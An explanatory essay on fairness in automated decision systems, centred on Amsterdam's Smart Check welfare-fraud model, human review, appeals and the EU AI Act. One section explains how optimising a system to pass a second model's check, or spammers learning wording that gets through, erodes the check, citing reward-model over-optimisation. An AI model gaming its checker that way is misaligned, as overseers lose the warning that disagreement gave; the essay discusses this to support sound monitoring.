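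Optimisation also tends to stop at the limit. The bank's best mixture of models had a gap of ten points because the limit was ten points, and any smaller gap would have reduced accuracy. If a regulator says that one group's approval rate must be at least 80% of another's, a company that optimises profit under that rule will often end up at 80%. If the constraint doesn't cover a profitable kind of harm, the unethical optimization principle from the previous section still applies to the remaining options.

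Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that fairness measures are at best diagnostics that can warn that a whole system of decisions may be discriminatory, and that builders should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. He asks whether using COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, since courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed, based on scores that are hard to understand or challenge.

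His other main example is software that screens job applicants. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors test whether the products predict job performance. One program gave the same video interview a much higher score when researchers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A program that scores people by their bookshelves could pass a fairness test by giving men and women equal average scores, yet still be useless to employers and demeaning to applicants.

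The criticism is a convincing argument against treating a passed test as proof of fairness, but a less convincing one against ever using constraints. The Brazilian students would be better off with a model that did not underestimate women's grades, even if universities have deeper problems. Narayanan himself says it is unclear whether the push for fairness in areas such as hiring has worsened injustice or merely failed to reduce it. A constraint seems reasonable as a minimum requirement, provided people also examine whether the system works and whether anyone should use it.

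Thomas and colleagues accept that their framework can't prevent harm the user never considered. Some harms also can't be expressed as a limit on a model's predictions. In the 2010s, the Dutch government used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the scandal led the cabinet to resign. Narayanan discusses it as one of many cases in which governments accused people using flawed data and gave them no chance to appeal. Equal error rates would have spread the false accusations more evenly, but the people accused would still have had no way to contest them.

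## Value checks outside the optimisation

A *value check* is a test of whether a system's results serve the goal and respect other values. It is done outside the optimisation by people, an audit or another model, and can use information the system's model never had, such as an applicant's own explanation. For example, the Dutch parents whom an automated system wrongly accused of fraud needed someone to re-examine their cases, which no constraint in training could provide. Organisations can run value checks before building a system, before releasing it, while it is in use, and after its decisions have taken effect.

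### Before anyone builds the model

The best time to find a bad label is before training. Reviewers can compare the label with a separate record of the outcome people want in a sample of cases. The hospital that used the health-care algorithm had both bills and diagnoses, so this comparison could have exposed the racial gap before any patient received a score.

Where no separate record exists, reviewers can still check whether the label is consistent. Suppose two investigators read the same 200 benefit applications, and each calls half of them suspicious. They would agree on about 100 by chance. If they agree on 140, they are only two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and a model trained on one investigator's labels will partly learn her habits. Higher agreement would be more reassuring, but it could also come from a shared prejudice.

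Reviewers should also ask whether a prediction would help anyone make the decision. Wang and colleagues discuss an example from economists who favour prediction, in which a forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. They found no policy problem this simple in their own analysis. For example, a student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case extra tutoring wouldn't keep her.

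The evidence that early checks work comes mostly from abandoned projects. LYFT, a proposed score for allocating donor kidneys, was dropped partly because it would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys. Oregon stopped using a tool for deciding which families social workers should investigate after critics reported racial bias in a similar tool. These cases show that early objections can stop a system, but nobody can observe what the abandoned systems would have done.

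Early reviewers also have to imagine side effects before there is any data on them. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical state that replaces its minimum driving age with a score for accident risk. Families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and teenagers who pass drive less carefully because they believe they are safe. A reviewer might foresee the moves but miss the change in how teenagers drive.

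### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. They find nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

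The city took nearly every precaution that experts recommend. Smart Check was a readable model of the same general kind as Caruana and colleagues' later pneumonia model. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and any earlier benefits. The builders left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

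The city also described Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, a public register of government software. According to the entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. One employee would check each application that the model flagged, another would investigate it, and a third would make the decision. Staff received training to counter *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much.

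The main opposition came from the Participation Council, a committee of 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Its comments led the city to use fewer features and drop age. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the project, calling it disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The objection has some force. Among 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent. A model that caught 24 of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would flag 97 honest people, or about four for every fraud it caught. The city could reply that it was also looking for serious mistakes, which are more common than fraud, and that its caseworkers already wrongly flagged many people.

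The city went ahead with the project. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) calls the advisory council's input valuable, but its advice was not binding. Members of the elected city council had even less influence because they learned of the project in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot.

### What the audit measured

Amsterdam audited the model for bias before the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an independent analysis by journalists. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The table compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in four ways under the first version of the model.

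| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on every measure except the last, on which Dutch applicants fare worse. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

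This measure depends on investigators' opinions about which applications deserve investigation, and the city admitted that these opinions were subjective. If investigators were too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, some of the model's mistakes about them would count as correct flags, and the gap would look smaller than it was. The figures in the table imply that investigators labelled about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones as worth investigating. The audit can't show how much of this difference came from the applicants and how much from the investigators.

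In 2022 the city tested the model on about 11 months of recent applications. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women.

The builders responded by changing how much each training case counted. Suppose the training data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as about 0.83, both groups contribute 50 cases worth investigating. Adjusting the remaining cases in the opposite direction makes them total 50 in each group too. The model is then less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as signs of a problem.

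After this reweighting, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the builders had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The share of flags that were wrong also differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants than before.

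### What the pilot found

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences for applicants. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers' process did and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The table shows which groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged.

| | By nationality | By sex |
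|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, 2022 test | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women |

The model flagged too many people because its builders trained it on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which concerned people whom investigators had labelled as worth investigating. In ordinary use, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, and a score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27 to 1 in favour of investigating. If half of the training cases but only 5% of real applicants deserve investigation, the true odds at that score are 19 times lower, or about a 6% chance. This calculation assumes that the two groups differ only in how common problems are.

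Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have raised the threshold, but that the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed. In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Suppose the model assessed equal numbers of men and women and wrongly flagged 120 people. A 22% difference would mean about 66 women and 54 men, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. A pilot of this size can reveal a very large bias but can't show that a model is fair.

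Accounts of the pilot also conflict. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same cases. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could only compare the pilot with earlier results, and a change in the applicants might explain part of the difference.

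The project's manager wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, announced in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed "enormous bias". According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024. It estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

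The pilot revealed problems that the audit of older applications had missed, which is good evidence for testing a system on live cases. Publishing the model's details worked less well as a check. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that it judges applications better than staff do.

### Can a person catch the model's mistakes?

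Many organisations rely on human review while a system is in use. A reviewer can notice an unusual fact missing from the model's features, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example. But she may also overrule the model when it is right.

Suppose a model is right in a share a of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of its mistakes and spoils a share s of its right answers. Review improves accuracy only if

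$$c\,(1-a) > s\,a$$

If the model is right about 900 out of 1,000 people, a reviewer who corrects 40% of its mistakes but overrules 5% of its right answers fixes 40 decisions and spoils 45. To improve on a model that is 90% accurate, she must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. With a 99% accurate model, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He argues that such policies can also do harm by making a faulty system seem safe and shifting blame to front-line staff. He proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works and then submit the plan to public review.

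Experiments on accuracy support some of this pessimism. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make results worse.

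These experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about current AI systems. They also measure average performance, but a value check may be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy. For example, if each of the 40 mistakes the reviewer fixes would have sent a harmless person to jail, and each of the 45 she introduces causes a short delay, the review does more good than harm.

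More recent results suggest it matters how work is divided between people and AI. In the Swedish mammography trial, where AI support improved detection, the program only selected which images needed a second radiologist, so nobody had to decide whether to overrule a finished assessment.

Reviewers can also trust a model too much or too little. The doctors who used the health-care algorithm corrected little of its racial gap, while the caseworkers in the jobseeker trial largely ignored their tool. An organisation can measure this by adding files with known errors to a reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many she catches. The test also needs files that the model got right, because a reviewer who overruled everything would catch every error.

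### Another model as the checker

Human review is slow, so an organisation may use a second model to check the first. Suppose the email provider uses a language model to read the spam folder and restore messages that look legitimate. Of the 1,000 messages from the cheap web host, it restores 80 of the 100 legitimate ones and 45 of the 900 spam messages. This is a large improvement for the small firms that were losing their invoices.

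But whether the language model classifies a message as legitimate is a proxy for whether the recipient wants it. The 20 legitimate messages it misses may come from the same few people every week, perhaps because they write in an unusual style. Spammers can also learn which wording gets through, which may raise the number of rescued spam messages from 45 to 400.

The benefit of a second model depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If two models each miss 20% of harmful decisions, together they miss 4% when their mistakes are unrelated and 20% when they miss the same decisions. A checker trained on hospital bills would have approved the health-care algorithm, because the algorithm predicted bills well.

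The check becomes weaker if builders optimise the system to pass it. If the provider retrains its spam filter to agree with the language model, the filter will also learn the language model's mistakes. The two will then disagree less often, which looks like progress, but the provider loses the warning that disagreement gave. Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of over-optimisation in reward models.

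A second model seems most useful for choosing which cases people should review. The organisation can keep its scores out of training. It can also have people examine a random sample of the cases the second model passes, because otherwise nobody will learn what both models miss.

### Appeals and the Dutch childcare scandal

An appeal gives the affected person a chance to correct the record. The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal shows what can happen without one. The national government used an algorithm to create risk profiles of people who claimed childcare benefits. Wang and colleagues say its use led to false fraud accusations against 30,000 parents, while the Pulitzer Center puts the number at nearly 35,000 over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants.

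The parents had no way to challenge the incorrect data behind many of the accusations, and the repayment demands put families in debt and pushed some into poverty.

A working appeal process could have corrected many of these cases individually, even if the model had stayed the same. Parents would have needed to see the reasons for the decision and the data behind it, and somebody would have needed the power to reverse it. Wang and colleagues argue that the cost of these steps undercuts the promised savings from automation. None of the eight systems they studied seemed to offer an adequate way to challenge decisions.

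Appeals miss people who don't know they have something to appeal. Patients whom the health-care algorithm overlooked received no accusation or rejection letter, so nothing prompted them to complain. Others may lack the time or confidence to challenge an official. If 30% of 1,000 wrongly accused people appeal and 80% of those succeed, the process clears 240 people and leaves 760 falsely accused. An agency that counted only successful appeals would miss those 760 errors.

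A right of appeal may also do little to make people accept a system. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition to it. Appeals may still correct errors, but an agency shouldn't treat them as a substitute for asking people beforehand whether they want the system.

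### Watching what happens afterwards

Some harms become visible only when an organisation compares many outcomes. No single patient could have discovered that Epic's first sepsis model performed much worse than the company claimed. After outside researchers published their test in 2021 and journalists reported on it, Epic stopped selling that version, which used the same model for every hospital. The monitoring worked, but only after hundreds of hospitals had been using the model.

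Organisations often don't check their models for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Rotterdam later suspended its system, which the journalists found was biased against groups including women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers.

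Monitoring also needs information about the people a model didn't flag. A city could investigate a small random sample of them, but this would put some honest people through an unpleasant process to improve a statistic. A light review of documents would be less intrusive than a home visit but would find less.

Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that discrimination can really be established only after it has occurred. She suggests that preventing fraud may be a better aim. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, proposed using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a system would still need checks, but a mistaken letter offering help usually does less harm than a mistaken investigation.

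### Who should have to prove that a system is acceptable?

Wang and colleagues argue that checks should start from the assumption that a system is unacceptable until its developers justify it. They criticise *predictive optimization*, which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They chose eight that were widespread, had serious consequences and were still in use, including COMPAS and the health-care algorithm, and tested each against seven criticisms.

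| Criticism | Example |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | A firm hires people with high predicted sales who are rude to customers |
| The label differs from the goal | A tutoring company measures quality by students' ratings, which are often biased |
| The training cases differ from the people scored | Some areas using a pretrial score have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending rate in its training data |
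| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two features is nearly as accurate as COMPAS |
| Technical fixes don't remove the causes of group differences | Equal error rates don't help defendants get to court |
| People can't effectively challenge decisions | Defendants can't correct the records that COMPAS uses |
| People adapt to the score | Applicants copy words from the job advertisement into their résumés |

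Wang and colleagues report concrete or partial evidence for all 56 combinations of system and criticism. They drew the criticisms from past controversies, so it is not surprising that the criticisms fit well-known controversial systems. Partial evidence includes research on related systems and the researchers' own analysis. The table shows that the seven problems are common, but not how serious each one is in a particular system.

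The burden-of-proof proposal doesn't depend on a perfect score in that table. Developers have the data, choose the label and often profit from the system, while the people it judges may not know it exists. Wang and colleagues list 27 questions that developers should be able to answer, but accept that the standard should vary. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday needs less justification than a court that jails people, especially since people can ignore an advertisement but can't choose another court.

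Wang and colleagues also describe alternatives to predictive systems. An agency could use a simple formula that people can calculate by hand, or a university could hold a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard. A lottery avoids ranking applicants by small score differences that mean little, but it would be a poor way to set bail. Wang and colleagues accept that a predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative causes other serious harms.

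Smart Check probably falls outside their definition because it learned from investigators' past judgements instead of predicting a future event. It still had several of the seven problems, so there is a good case for applying the burden of proof more widely.

### Are algorithms easier to correct than people?

The main counterargument is that a biased algorithm is easier to correct than a biased person. Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the health-care study, has argued this, and *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) applies the argument to the law. If an employer rejects a woman, it may be impossible to find out whether her sex influenced the decision, since the employer may lie or not know. With an algorithm, investigators can examine the training data and the label, then change one detail of an application and run it again. But this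 works only if the law requires organisations to keep the records and give investigators access to them.

The Amsterdam case supports the claim about inspection. The city could measure the model's errors by group, and outside journalists could repeat much of the analysis. While building the model, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers' decisions and found that they were biased too.

The case is weaker evidence for the claim about correction. Reweighting worked immediately on the builders' data, but the improvement did not last in the pilot. The health-care algorithm was easier to repair because the hospital's records contained a much better label, whereas the label for welfare fraud was itself an investigator's judgement.

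When the city stopped Smart Check, it returned to the caseworkers' process, although its own analysis had found that process biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objected that this decision also had biased results. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but as of mid-2025 it had postponed it several times.

Placing the burden of proof only on new systems can keep a worse process in place. Amsterdam was probably right to stop a model that was no more accurate than its staff and flagged more people. But if the model had found the same number of problems with half as many wrongful investigations, returning to the old process would have harmed honest applicants. The fairest approach would be to test both processes by the same measures and require the city to justify whichever one it keeps.

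### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these checks compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that help public authorities decide who receives welfare benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The article sets no minimum share of errors they must catch, so a company might comply without showing that its reviewers improve decisions.

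Article 27 requires public bodies and some private companies, including lenders that score people's creditworthiness, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who might be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. According to National Law Review, these include systems for employment, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028.

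Until then, organisations in the EU must follow data protection law, which requires impact assessments for risky uses of personal data and restricts fully automated decisions. Under the amended Article 27, they may reuse parts of a data protection assessment in the new rights assessment, and the EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire. This reduces duplicated work. However, Amsterdam carried out both kinds of assessment and discovered only through a pilot that its model didn't work.

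The amendment also makes bias audits easier. Checking whether a system treats groups differently can require sensitive data, such as ethnicity. The new Article 4a lets more organisations use such data for this purpose, under strict safeguards, when it is strictly necessary and no other data would do. The article permits these checks but doesn't require them for organisations that only use a high-risk system, or for the makers and users of other AI systems.

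A company that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the relevant deadline can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in 2028 that doesn't meet them, if the first copy went on sale before December 2027.

Some places already require narrower checks. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get a bias audit before they use AI to screen staff.
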